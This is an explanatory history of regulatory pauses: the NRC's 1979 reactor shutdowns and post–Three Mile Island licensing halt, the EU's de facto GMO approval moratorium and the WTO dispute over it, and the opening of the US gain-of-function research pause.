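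An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down at the same time, and both motions load the pipe. Stone & Webster's program calculated the largest load each motion could cause but not when it would occur. It then added the loads with their plus and minus signs, so that a push in one direction cancelled a push in the other. Engineers can do this only if they know how the two loads line up in time. Suppose the sideways shaking produces a peak load of +10 and the vertical shaking a peak of −7. The program would give a total of 3. A common rule when the timing is unknown is to take the square root of the sum of the squares, here √(100 + 49), or about 12.2. The pipe might therefore have to bear about four times the load engineers had checked it for. According to Devanney's *without regard to economic and social*, a critic's account of the episode, the loads calculated for the real plants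 were between a third and a sixth of what they should have been.

According to the NRC's public notice (1979), the error surfaced by chance while Stone & Webster was rechecking some pipes at Beaver Valley because of an unrelated modification. The firm had also learned that certain valves were heavier than the designers had assumed. A newer program predicted much higher stresses than the old one. In October 1978 the plant's owner told the NRC about a mistake in hand calculations, and in December it mentioned, without explanation, that the two programs added forces differently. NRC inspectors telephoned the plant repeatedly but did not learn the cause until a meeting on 8 March. Over the following weekend, NRC reviewers sat in Stone & Webster's Boston office while its engineers reran the calculations, and saw that many pipes exceeded their limits.

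Some of these pipes were part of the circuit that holds the reactor's cooling water, and others belonged to the systems that would cool the reactor if that circuit leaked. A single earthquake could therefore cause an accident and also disable the equipment needed to respond to it.

Stone & Webster's witnesses told Congress that the NRC had milder options: run the reactors at lower power, keep an earthquake watch, or put more staff on site. The NRC (1979) answered each in a letter to Representative John Dingell. Lower power would not reduce the pressure and temperature in the pipes, so it would not reduce the stress. Nobody could forecast earthquakes, and a warning would not strengthen a pipe. Extra staff might help after the damage, but nobody could say how much.

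The NRC set unusually concrete conditions for restarting the reactors. Each owner had 20 days to say why it should not have to recalculate the stresses with a sound computer program, strengthen whatever failed, and keep its plant shut until it had finished. The NRC tested the replacement programs on standard problems with known answers and had consultants check a sample of the pipes independently. It told other operators that, until the owners had completed the work, it was prudent to assume that the safety margins might be too small. The owners had to prove that their plants were strong enough, and all five reactors eventually returned to service.

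When the NRC asked other operators how they did these calculations, it found that about two dozen plants had used some form of the same method of adding earthquake forces, half of them extensively. It required their owners to produce plans for re-evaluation but did not order a general shutdown. The regulators were partly at fault, since the NRC conceded that no specific guidance on combining these forces had existed when its predecessor approved the five plants. Devanney puts the capacity taken offline at 4.025 gigawatts, though that seems to include Surry 2, which was already out of service for repairs.

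### What the accident disproved

Fifteen days later, on 28 March, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost much of its cooling water. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The emergency cooling pumps started as designed, but the operators misread the plant's condition and cut the flow to a trickle. The water soon fell below the top of the reactor's core, which holds the fuel, and about half of the core melted.

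Regulators and industry had assumed that a reactor was most likely to lose cooling water through a break in a large pipe. In 1972 and 1973 the NRC's predecessor had held 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling systems, which filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The emergency cooling system at Three Mile Island worked, but a minor fault and mistakes by the crew defeated it. Walker and Wellock add that similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had gathered the reports and passed on the lesson.

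Experts had also considered an accident this severe extremely unlikely. Their main numerical support was a 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who estimated that reactors posed far less risk than fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics complained that the study missed many ways an accident could happen, and in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

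One part of the safety argument proved correct. The containment, the thick building around the reactor, did not fail, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Careful studies over two decades found no increase in cancer nearby that could be attributed to the accident. The response outside the plant went much worse. Experts disagreed in public about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, although it contained too little oxygen to do so. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

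### A halt before anyone declared one

The NRC began its licensing halt without a formal decision. Its staff were busy with the damaged reactor and with investigations, and the agency issued no operating licences or construction permits for the rest of 1979. In the autumn the commissioners made the halt deliberate by ruling that no new permit or licence could take effect without their own vote. Until then, the approval of a licensing board, a panel that heard individual cases, had normally been enough.

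The halt covered reactors that companies wanted to build or start, while about seventy others kept their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the whole DC-10 airliner fleet that June, but the NRC singled out only the reactors most like the damaged one. Seven other working reactors came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Their owners shut them down or kept them shut that spring to improve equipment and retrain operators, and most were running again by the summer. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island was already shut for refuelling on the day of the accident and did not restart until October 1985.

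Halting new licences while leaving operating reactors running makes more sense as a way to limit the loss of electricity than as a way to reduce the immediate danger, since a reactor with no fuel in it cannot melt. Closing seventy reactors would have removed more than a tenth of the country's electricity, while withholding licences from a few finished plants took away electricity that nobody was yet using. The burden fell on the owners of those plants. In November 1979 the president of the Atomic Industrial Forum (1979), the industry's trade association, protested that "an indefinite hold on nuclear licensing" would hurt the country. He urged members to write to the commissioners, who he thought were hearing more from critics and congressmen than from the industry.

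### Kemeny, Carter and Rogovin

President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. In its report at the end of October 1979, the commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if the operators had not interfered with it. It attributed the operators' mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures and a regulator that had concentrated on equipment. It recommended replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator answerable to the president.

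The Kemeny Commission split over whether to recommend a moratorium on new construction. Its twelve members voted on several versions, but none received the seven votes needed for a majority. They agreed instead that the regulator should decide case by case. Before granting any new permit or licence, it should consider which of the new safety improvements the plant needed, examine whether the company was competent to run it, and require approved state and local emergency plans. These recommendations supplied much of the test for ending the licensing pause. In late November the House of Representatives voted down a proposal by Representative Edward Markey to suspend construction permits for about six months.

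Neither vote ended the halt, because the NRC did not need anyone's approval to withhold its own licences. Carter responded to the Kemeny report on 7 December. According to the text that the NRC (1980) quoted to a member of the public, he noted that the agency could license plants individually but had said it would pause to put "its house in order". He endorsed the pause but, in a passage quoted in another NRC document, asked the agency to finish as quickly as it could, and within six months at most. It should then resume licensing promptly, he said, because the country needed new plants to reduce its dependence on foreign oil. Carter kept the five-member commission, strengthened the chairman's role, and replaced the chairman, Joseph Hendrie, with another commissioner, John Ahearne.

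Carter's six-month deadline put pressure on the NRC, but he had no power to issue a licence himself. He also did not say what should happen if the deadline passed and the reforms were incomplete.

The NRC's own inquiry, led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, finished in January 1980 and was, if anything, harsher than Kemeny's. It described the agency as not so much mismanaged as unmanaged, and it too recommended a single administrator. It also judged that the fuel would have begun to melt within an hour if the operators had not closed a backup valve when they did. In fact, much of the fuel had already melted. Engineers could not see inside the reactor until 1982, when they lowered a camera into it, and they took several more years to establish how much had melted. The NRC had resumed licensing long before then. Both inquiries and the agency had to decide how to respond to the accident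 while they still underestimated its severity.

### The lists that ended the pause

The NRC worked toward ending the halt through a series of staff reports. The first, NUREG-0578, was published in July 1979 and covered short-term lessons. According to the NRC's summary, the staff proposed 20 licensing requirements and three matters for new regulations, to be carried out at operating plants in two stages over sixteen months. Several proposals responded directly to the accident and would give operators an instrument showing whether a relief valve was really open, another showing how close the cooling water was to boiling, and an adviser with engineering training on every shift.

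A draft of the second report, NUREG-0660, followed on 10 December, three days after Carter's statement. It combined the recommendations of all the investigations into one action plan. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts that reviewed the NRC's safety work, told Ahearne it understood that a main purpose of the draft was to set criteria for ending the pause (ACRS, 1980). The halt had therefore gone its first eight months without written criteria for ending it.

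In December 1979 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS 1979) judged that existing reactors posed no more risk than many other technologies. It still favoured major improvements, because it believed that the public wanted nuclear power to be safer than comparable activities, wanted more assurance that it was, and would pay for both. On this view the halt was partly about confidence, because a reactor as safe as a chemical works could still need better evidence of its safety.

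With dozens of items in the plan, the NRC had to decide which ones a new plant must complete before it started. In March 1980 the ACRS (1980) advised that some should not hold up operating licences, including one connected with a programme of detailed reliability studies. In June the staff published NUREG-0694, which sorted the requirements for new operating licences by deadline:

| Deadline | Examples |
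| --- | --- |
| Before loading fuel and testing at low power | A technical adviser on every shift; a direct signal of whether relief valves are open; better emergency procedures for small leaks |
| Before running at full power | Special low-power exercises for operators; training in handling a damaged core; improved emergency plans |
| By a fixed later date | Vents to release gas trapped in the reactor; tests of relief and safety valves; shielding so that staff could reach equipment after an accident |
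| After further study and new regulations | Whether a plant must be able to withstand a badly damaged core; how far from cities companies should build |

The requirements in the first two rows mostly concerned people, procedures and instruments, which a company could change in months. The later rows covered the engineering work and the hardest question the accident raised, which was how a plant would handle its fuel once it had melted. In June the commissioners declared the list necessary and sufficient as a response to Three Mile Island. In November 1980 the staff clarified the requirements in NUREG-0737, which covered old and new plants, and moved several deadlines into 1982.

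### First low power, then full power

The NRC issued the first new licence on 29 February 1980, eleven months after the accident and before the staff had finished the lists. It allowed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, to load fuel at Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee and test the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power. The NRC granted similar licences for North Anna 2 in Virginia on 11 April and Salem 2 in New Jersey on 18 April.

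A low-power licence reduced the possible harm because a reactor running at lower power builds up less short-lived radioactive material. The reactor at Three Mile Island held 66 million curies of iodine-131 when running close to full power, but at 5 percent it would never have held much more than 3 million. It would also have had far less heat to remove after a shutdown. Operators used the period to practise cooling a reactor without its main pumps, a skill that had mattered at Three Mile Island. The NRC thus got evidence about the crews and the plant from operation, at a scale where a mistake would do less damage. Biologists after Asilomar similarly began with the experiments that needed the least containment.

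North Anna 2 received the first full-power licence on 21 August 1980, just under seventeen months after the accident and about eleven weeks past Carter's limit. Sequoyah 1 followed on 17 September and Salem 2 in May 1981.

The NRC licensed Sequoyah to run at full power with a known weakness in its containment, before the Tennessee Valley Authority had shown that its proposed safeguard would work. At Three Mile Island, hydrogen from the overheated fuel had leaked into the containment and burned, raising the pressure to about 28 pounds per square inch in a building designed for about 60. Sequoyah had a different type of containment, which used large beds of ice to condense escaping steam and was designed for only about 12. A similar burn might have broken it, although such buildings can usually bear more than their design pressure. The company proposed igniters that would burn off the hydrogen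 in small amounts before it could build up. The NRC granted the full-power licence on condition that the company show in the following months that the igniters would work.

### Emergency planning and a new veto

The NRC published a new rule on emergency planning on 19 August 1980, two days before it licensed North Anna 2 for full power, and the rule took effect in November. Until then, detailed planning had concentrated on a few miles around a plant, and the improvised evacuation of 1979 had shown that this was inadequate. The rule called for plans to protect people within about 10 miles of a plant from a radioactive cloud, and people within about 50 miles from contaminated food and water. No new plant could run at full power unless the NRC found reasonable assurance that those measures could and would be taken. The Federal Emergency Management Agency would judge the plans of state and local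 governments.

Those governments were independent of the NRC and the electricity company, so the rule, which was meant to make reactors safer, also gave them power over a plant's opening. The effect was clearest at Shoreham on Long Island, New York, where the rule became a means of stopping a plant altogether. In 1983 the surrounding county decided that no plan could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in one. The finished plant received a full-power licence in 1989, but by then its owner had agreed with the state to close it, and it never entered commercial service.

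### Why the orders had already stopped

The halt on operating licences lasted less than a year and a half, though people sometimes blame the accident for the long gap in American reactor building. Companies went on completing plants they had begun in the 1970s, and the number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

Orders for new reactors had collapsed several years earlier. Electricity companies ordered about forty in 1973 but only about thirteen from 1975 to 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and grew at less than half that rate afterwards, so companies needed fewer plants of any kind. Inflation and high interest rates made nuclear plants especially unattractive because they cost a great deal to build and little to run. By the time the NRC was examining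 the Surry pipes, the owner had already cancelled a third and fourth reactor there. The NRC also lists Haven 2 in Wisconsin as cancelled in 1978 and its twin as cancelled in 1980.

The accident still mattered because the new requirements added expense and delay, public support fell, and companies considering new orders had one more reason to refuse. But with only two orders in 1978, the accident probably did more to prevent a recovery than to cause the decline, and nobody can tell how strong a recovery would have been. Critics of regulation can fairly reply that stricter rules had also raised costs before 1979, so the economic and safety reasons overlap.

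The fate of the construction permits supports this reading. Six power plants were waiting for permits when the accident happened, and in January 1981 the NRC was still considering what to require of them. One option, described in an NRC letter (1981), was to wait until the agency had written all its new regulations, treating these plants as the first of a new generation. The staff preferred to apply the old rules, add the relevant parts of the action plan, and require commitments on unsettled issues such as siting and damaged cores. The NRC adopted a rule along those lines in January 1982, but it came too late for the applicants, who gave up all six projects. The agency did not authorise construction of another power reactor until 2012.

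The formal end of the regulatory halt had no practical effect on these plants. Measuring the pause by the date of the next new reactor would give a length of more than thirty years, but that figure would mostly reflect the electricity market.

### California's wait for a waste site

Some states had stopped new reactors before the accident because the federal government had found nowhere to put spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. In 1970 the government chose an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, without studying the geology thoroughly, and two years later it had to drop the plan when local scientists' objections proved right. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* lists Rhode Island in 1974 and California in 1976 among the first states to restrict new plants. Twelve others followed. Some of them required a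 vote of the legislature or the public, and others put off new plants until there was a permanent federal waste site.

In June 1976, California's legislature barred the state's energy commission from approving a new nuclear plant until the commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level waste. Days later, voters rejected a stricter ballot measure by about two to one. In 1978 the commission looked for such a technology and found none. Plants that the state exempted, such as Diablo Canyon on the central coast, could go ahead.

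Electricity companies challenged California's law, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, so a state ban based on safety would have been invalid. The law survived because the court accepted California's argument that its concern was economic. The state argued that if waste had nowhere to go, a plant might have to shut early, and its customers would pay for it.

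The NRC set the requirements for new plants, judged whether they had met them, and could let them meet some requirements later. California's moratorium depends on federal approval of a waste disposal method, which no one in the state and no company that wants to build there can grant. Reactors that are less likely to melt down would not help end it, because the condition concerns only waste.

Other states have since lifted their restrictions without waiting for a permanent repository for spent fuel, which the United States still lacks. Wisconsin repealed its moratorium in 2016 and Kentucky did so in 2017. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, almost half of the states with restrictions have now lifted them, including Illinois in 2025 and New Jersey in 2026. Legislators in these states wanted more electricity, lower carbon emissions and new investment. California kept its law at least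 into 2025, when its legislature was considering a bill to exempt small reactors. The 1976 law restricts only new plants, so the state could still vote in 2022 to keep Diablo Canyon running until as late as 2030.

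## The European Union's halt on GMO approvals, 1998–2004

From late 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified organism (GMO) for sale. A GMO is a living thing whose genes people have altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. Most of the GMOs awaiting approval were crops, such as maize that makes its own insecticide. The halt was a de facto moratorium because no EU law or formal decision declared it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, later denied that there had been one. The American NRC, by contrast, had acknowledged its licensing pause, and the president had set a limit on it. The EU halt is puzzling because the approval procedure had a deadline at almost every step.

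### The path of an application

Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), a company needed written consent before it could sell a GMO anywhere in the EU. An application went through up to six steps:

1. The company applied to the national authority of the country where it first wanted to sell the product, and included an assessment of the risks to health and the environment.
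2. The authority had 90 days to reject the application or send it to the Commission with a favourable opinion. Time spent waiting for further information from the company did not count.
3. The Commission passed the file to the other member states. If none objected within 60 days, the first authority had to give its consent, which was valid throughout the EU.
4. If a state objected, with reasons, and the national authorities could not agree, the Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of officials from the member states.
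5. If the committee rejected the draft or gave no opinion, the Commission sent a proposal to the Council, where government ministers vote.
6. If the Council had not acted after three months, the Commission had to adopt the proposal itself. The first authority then had to give its consent.

The committee and the Council both voted by qualified majority, which gave larger countries more votes. In 1999 the EU's fifteen members had 87 votes between them, and a Commission proposal needed 62 to pass, so any group with 26 could block one. The five governments that led the halt had 30: France and Italy had 10 each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2.

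Thirty votes could prevent a majority at the fourth and fifth steps, but the sixth step was designed to break that deadlock by letting the Commission approve an application alone. On paper, then, a blocking minority could delay an application by only a few months. To stop every application, the five also needed either the Commission not to use this last-resort power or national authorities to hold up files before or after the vote, and both happened.

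### Two declarations in June 1999

The last approval of a GM crop before the halt came in April 1998, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999), and the last approval of any GMO came that October, according to *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, a legal analysis by Wüger (2006). CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported that in December environment ministers agreed to read parts of a planned revision of Directive 90/220 into the existing law before the European Parliament had given its opinion on the revision. Applicants thus began to face requirements that were not yet law.

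France wanted a formal moratorium, but EU environment ministers meeting in Luxembourg rejected it after twenty hours of talks (Castle, 1999, *EU agrees on tougher GM food control*). Britain had objected that a moratorium would be illegal because the directive gave every applicant the right to a decision. Eleven applications were pending. Before the meeting, a Commission spokesman had told The Independent that the aim was a declaration of current practice, because there "isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products". Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reports that Jürgen Trittin, the German environment minister, told reporters afterwards to expect a "de facto moratorium", although for legal reasons ministers could not use the name.

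Twelve of the fifteen governments signed one of two declarations, both reproduced in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg pledged to seek a suspension of new authorisations until the EU adopted rules on labelling and on traceability, which means keeping records that follow a product through each stage of production and sale. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and said they would authorise no GMO until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment.

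The five states had tied the end of their halt to a regulation coming into force, which anyone could check. The seven had asked for proof of no harm, which amounted to a ban if read literally. Yet the seven were more flexible when the first vote came in 2004.

Both groups listed much the same gaps. They wanted labels and traceability, monitoring of products after they went on sale, and risk assessments that took account of European ecosystems. Oilseed rape, for example, can cross with wild relatives that grow around European fields, whereas maize, which comes from Mexico, had no wild relatives in Europe. The seven also asked who would pay for environmental damage. The governments said that the rules were inadequate and that they needed to restore public and market trust, but none claimed to have found that a particular crop was dangerous.

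Much of the distrust came from food scares that had nothing to do with genetic modification. The worst was bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that eating it was the likely cause of a fatal brain disease in people. Later that year, American shipments of modified soya began reaching Europe, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. A few weeks before the Luxembourg meeting, Belgian shops cleared their shelves of chicken and eggs because dioxin, a poison, had got into animal feed.

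People had learned from BSE that officials could be wrong about a food's safety for years. BSE was not evidence about modified maize, but it gave people a reason to doubt official assurances that modified crops were safe. Labels appealed to governments partly because they let shoppers who doubted those assurances avoid modified food.

### Requests, re-applications and silence

The Commission did not publicly accept that approvals could stop. BioWorld reported that Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, told the governments behind the French declaration in a letter that the Commission had a "clear legal obligation" to follow the directive, and asked what changes they wanted. She was in a weak position to insist because the whole Commission had resigned in March 1999 over a report on fraud and mismanagement, and its members were serving as caretakers. Any Commission would have found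 it hard to approve a crop over the objections of twelve governments.

Wüger describes how the applications then stalled. Member states repeatedly asked companies for more information, and each request could pause the time limits. The procedure as a whole had no maximum length. Many companies voluntarily met requirements from the revised directive before it took effect, hoping to satisfy the objectors. When it took effect in October 2002, companies had to update their applications and authorities had to assess them again. A few products got through every other step, but the national authority did not issue the consent it was legally required to give.

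Each of these delays looked reasonable on its own. Regulators are supposed to raise new questions when they have them, and an application filed under an old law may well need updating. The pattern was visible only across all the applications, and the governments had announced it in advance.

The halt applied to new approvals and did not affect GMOs already on the market. Companies could still sell some foods made from approved crops, such as Bt11 maize, after notifying the Commission under a 1997 regulation on novel foods. The countries could therefore block new products while European livestock continued to eat imported modified feed.

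### New rules, then sweet corn

The EU met the five governments' demands in stages. In March 2001 it adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which replaced Directive 90/220. France and Italy abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2001). The new directive required companies to assess indirect and delayed effects and to monitor products after sale, and it replaced permanent consents with ones that companies must renew after at most ten years. It kept the same approval route from committee to Council to Commission, so it did not address the deadlock.

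Two regulations followed in September 2003 and applied from 18 April 2004. Regulation 1829/2003 moved the risk assessment of modified food and feed to the new European Food Safety Authority and required labels on all food and feed made from GMOs. Regulation 1830/2003 required businesses at each stage of the supply chain to keep records and pass them on. Accurate labels depended on these records for products such as highly refined maize oil, which contains so little DNA, if any, that a laboratory may be unable to tell whether the maize was modified.

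A month later the Commission approved sweet corn from Bt11, a maize that carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and so makes a protein that kills certain insects. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004) contains the history of the file:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 11 February 1999 | Novartis, whose seed business later became part of Syngenta, applies in the Netherlands |
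| 12 May 2000 | Dutch assessors conclude that the corn is as safe as ordinary sweet corn |
| 15 June 2000 | The Commission circulates the assessment, and other states object within 60 days |
| 13 December 2000 | The Commission asks its Scientific Committee on Food for an opinion |
| 17 April 2002 | The committee reaches the same conclusion as the Dutch assessors |
| 26 November 2003 | The French food safety agency raises concerns, which the Commission considers nothing new |
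| 4 February 2004 | The committee of member states has given no opinion, so the Commission turns to the Council |
| 26 April 2004 | Ministers vote without reaching a majority either way |
| 19 May 2004 | The Commission authorises the corn for ten years |

The scientists had finished their assessment by April 2002. The next two years were mostly spent on legislation, and the Commission took the file to the Council once the labelling rules were about to apply. David Byrne, the commissioner for health and consumer protection, said of the approval, "Food safety is therefore not an issue, it is a question of consumer choice," in a press release reprinted as Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004). By his account, the halt ended because labels now gave shoppers a choice. The settlement was procedural, and the scientific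 conclusion was the same at the end as it had been four years earlier.

According to the press release, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom voted in favour; Denmark, Greece, France, Luxembourg, Austria and Portugal voted against; and Belgium, Germany and Spain abstained. With the weights then in force, that was 35 votes for, 29 against and 23 abstaining, far from the 62 needed to approve or reject the corn.

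Of the five governments that had demanded rules on labelling and traceability, only Italy voted for the first product to reach them under those rules. The other four voted against it. Among the seven that had asked for proof of no harm, only Austria voted against. Objections to this particular corn may explain some of these votes, since the French agency had questions about it. Still, the votes suggest that most of the five had always wanted more than their published condition for ending the halt. The halt ended because the Commission used a power it had possessed all along, against the wishes of most of the governments that had started it.

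The secretary general of the biotechnology industry's European association told Scott, in *Euro GM moratorium ends*, that the approval was "a step forward, but not really a very big one." It covered imports of fresh and canned sweet corn from a maize line whose grain Europeans had been importing since 1998, and European farmers still could not grow the maize.

### The case at the World Trade Organization

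By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had taken the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which judges trade disputes between governments. Together the three countries grew about 80 percent of the world's modified crops. The United States formally complained in May 2003, and the WTO set up a panel to hear the case in August. The complaint probably added to the Commission's reasons for acting, but the labelling regulations were already close to adoption, so nobody can say how much difference it made.

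The dispute was mainly about whether the EU had complied with the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which are rules that protect people, animals and plants from hazards such as pests, diseases and contaminated food. Under the relevant provisions, a government must base such a measure on a risk assessment. If the scientific evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally on the evidence it has, provided that it seeks more. It must also complete its approval procedures "without undue delay".

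The complainants argued that the halt was itself a sanitary measure. If the panel had agreed, the EU would have needed a risk assessment that justified stopping every GMO, and the panel would almost certainly have had to consider whether GMOs are safe. The EU replied that approvals had only slowed while its authorities requested information and rewrote their laws, which it considered legitimate reasons for taking time. In February 2006 the Commission called the claim of a moratorium "self-evidently untrue", according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal*, and pointed to more than 30 modified products that the EU had approved over the years.

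The panel published its report in September 2006 and accepted neither account in full. According to the official summary in the WTO's *EC* (short for European Communities, the EU's name at the WTO), it found that a general de facto moratorium had been in effect in August 2003. The moratorium was general because it applied to every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. The panel attributed it to the acts and omissions of the five governments, the Commission, or both. Trittin had said much the same in 1999.

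But the panel also decided that the moratorium was not a sanitary measure, because the EU had not set a level of protection or concluded anything about the products. It had only postponed its decisions, which was a matter of procedure. The EU therefore did not need a risk assessment for the halt, but it did have to process applications at a reasonable pace. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

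The panel treated the national bans differently. Under a safeguard clause in Directive 90/220, a country could provisionally ban a product that the EU had already approved if it had good reason to think it dangerous. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed nine such bans. Because these were safety decisions about particular products, they required a risk assessment, and the governments had none that met the standard. The EU argued that the bans were provisional measures taken while the evidence was insufficient. The panel rejected this argument because nothing in the record showed that the evidence was too thin for a risk assessment, and the EU's own scientific committees had already reviewed the bans and had not found them justified.

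This gave governments an awkward incentive to delay decisions rather than ban products. Both approaches lost in this case, but a government that banned a product had to defend its science, while one that never answered the application only had to explain the delay.

The panel did not address whether GMOs are safe or differ in any relevant way from conventional crops. It did not question the EU's right to assess each product before approving it. It also declined to rule on whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law, a question many people following the case had hoped it would settle.

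The EU did not appeal, and each side described the outcome in its own favor. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium* reports that the Commission considered the ruling obsolete because the EU had decided on ten applications since 2003 and was reviewing more than thirty others. The US Trade Representative's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006) claimed victory on the central points but did not mention that the panel had rejected the argument that the moratorium needed a risk assessment. It also insisted that the halt continued, because many products were still stuck and the few approvals had come only after needless delays. American industry groups, which had a stake in the dispute, put their lost exports at about 300 million dollars a year.

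### Deadlock as the normal state

Bt11 set the pattern for later approvals. Wüger (2006) found that the Council still regularly failed to reach a majority and that the Commission had approved GMOs on its own since 2003. The governments could sometimes agree to reject a Commission proposal. In June 2005 the Commission proposed that several countries lift their bans, and ministers upheld the bans, according to *Environment Council* (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union, 2005). The minister chairing the meeting was from Luxembourg, which had one of the bans.

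Applications to grow modified crops were less successful than applications to import them. In February 2014, 19 of the EU's 28 governments opposed a maize called 1507, for which the companies had first sought approval in 2001. That still fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject the application. The Commission was then supposed to approve the maize, but it held back, much as its predecessor had in 1999.

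In March 2015 the European Parliament and Council amended Directive 2001/18 to let member states restrict or ban the growing of a GMO that the EU has approved, for reasons such as land-use planning, farm policy or the effect on neighbouring growers. More than half of the member states had used this opt-out by the end of 2015. They may not justify a ban by citing a risk to health or the environment that contradicts the EU's own assessment. California likewise had to defend its reactor moratorium on grounds other than safety.

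The opt-out covers only cultivation, so a country that uses it still has to admit modified feed. With the opt-out, a government that opposed a crop had less to lose from being outvoted, because it could still keep the crop off its own fields. The opt-out did not lead to majorities in the Council or to many new crops. MON 810, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, was still the only modified crop that European farmers grew commercially in 2025.

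### Plants from new genomic techniques

Plant breeders have since learned to alter a plant's existing DNA at a chosen point (targeted mutagenesis) or to insert a gene from a plant it could naturally cross with (cisgenesis). In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with new mutagenesis techniques fell under the GMO laws, so they had to go through the approval procedure that had stalled so many others. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted them on 17 June 2026.

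The new regulation divides plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified that a plant qualifies, it no longer needs a GMO authorisation, and only the seed must carry a label. All other plants fall into category 2 and stay under the existing rules, including risk assessment, authorisation, traceability, labelling and the national right to forbid cultivation. A plant altered to tolerate a weedkiller or to make a known insecticide belongs to category 2 however small the change, so the traits that dominated the disputes of the 1990s remain under the existing rules.

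For category 1 plants, the EU has moved the burden of proof back. The breeder has to show that the plant resembles one from ordinary breeding, but nobody has to prove it safe in advance. The Polish news site Interia reports in *Nie wiemy, jaki to może mieć wpływ na ludzi* that the European Food Safety Authority and several national academies have concluded that such plants pose no hazards beyond those of conventional breeding.

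Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a court challenge to the regulation, saying there was no evidence for the EU's assurances and nobody knew how the plants might affect people. The court registered the Slovak case in September 2026, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* by GMWatch, which campaigns against GMOs. Eight companies that sell GMO-free products and four farming associations have also asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation, according to taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*. They argue that counting altered DNA letters is a poor way to sort plants, because a small change can have a large effect, and that pollen will carry the new genes into organic crops. The court has yet to find their case admissible.

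The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, as the European Commission explains, all these plants remain subject to the existing GMO rules, and anyone who wants to market one must take it through the same committee and Council.

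## The US pauses on gain-of-function research, 2012–2017 and since 2025

European governments stopped new modified crops by leaving applications undecided. The US government has twice acted more openly, stopping a kind of virus research by refusing to fund it. This research is part of a wider field called gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger property. Most of this work is uncontroversial. For example, vaccine makers adapt flu viruses to grow well in hens' eggs, which does not make the viruses more dangerous to people. The dispute is over a small set of experiments that might make a virus spread more easily between people or make them sicker.

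Scientists who support these experiments want to know which changes could let an animal virus spread among people, so that health officials can watch for those changes in nature and prepare vaccines. Opponents say the experiments may create a virus that does not exist in nature, and that one infected laboratory worker could carry it out of the building.

### Bird flu in ferrets

The dispute began in 2011 over H5N1, a bird flu virus that occasionally infected people who handled sick poultry. About 60 percent of people with a confirmed infection had died, although doctors probably missed milder cases. The virus hardly ever passed between people. Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separately set out to learn whether it could come to spread easily. Each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between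 ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH helped fund both groups.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts advising the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the details needed to repeat the work, a request it had never made before. The leaders of NIH defended the experiments in the Washington Post that month. In 2012 Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's institute for infectious diseases, argued that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature and that the knowledge was worth the risk. In *The Fauci factor* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has opposed such experiments for years, objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits when Fauci wrote this. He is right about the order of events, since the government commissioned its first full study of the risks and benefits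 only after the dispute had broken out.

### Sixty days that became a year

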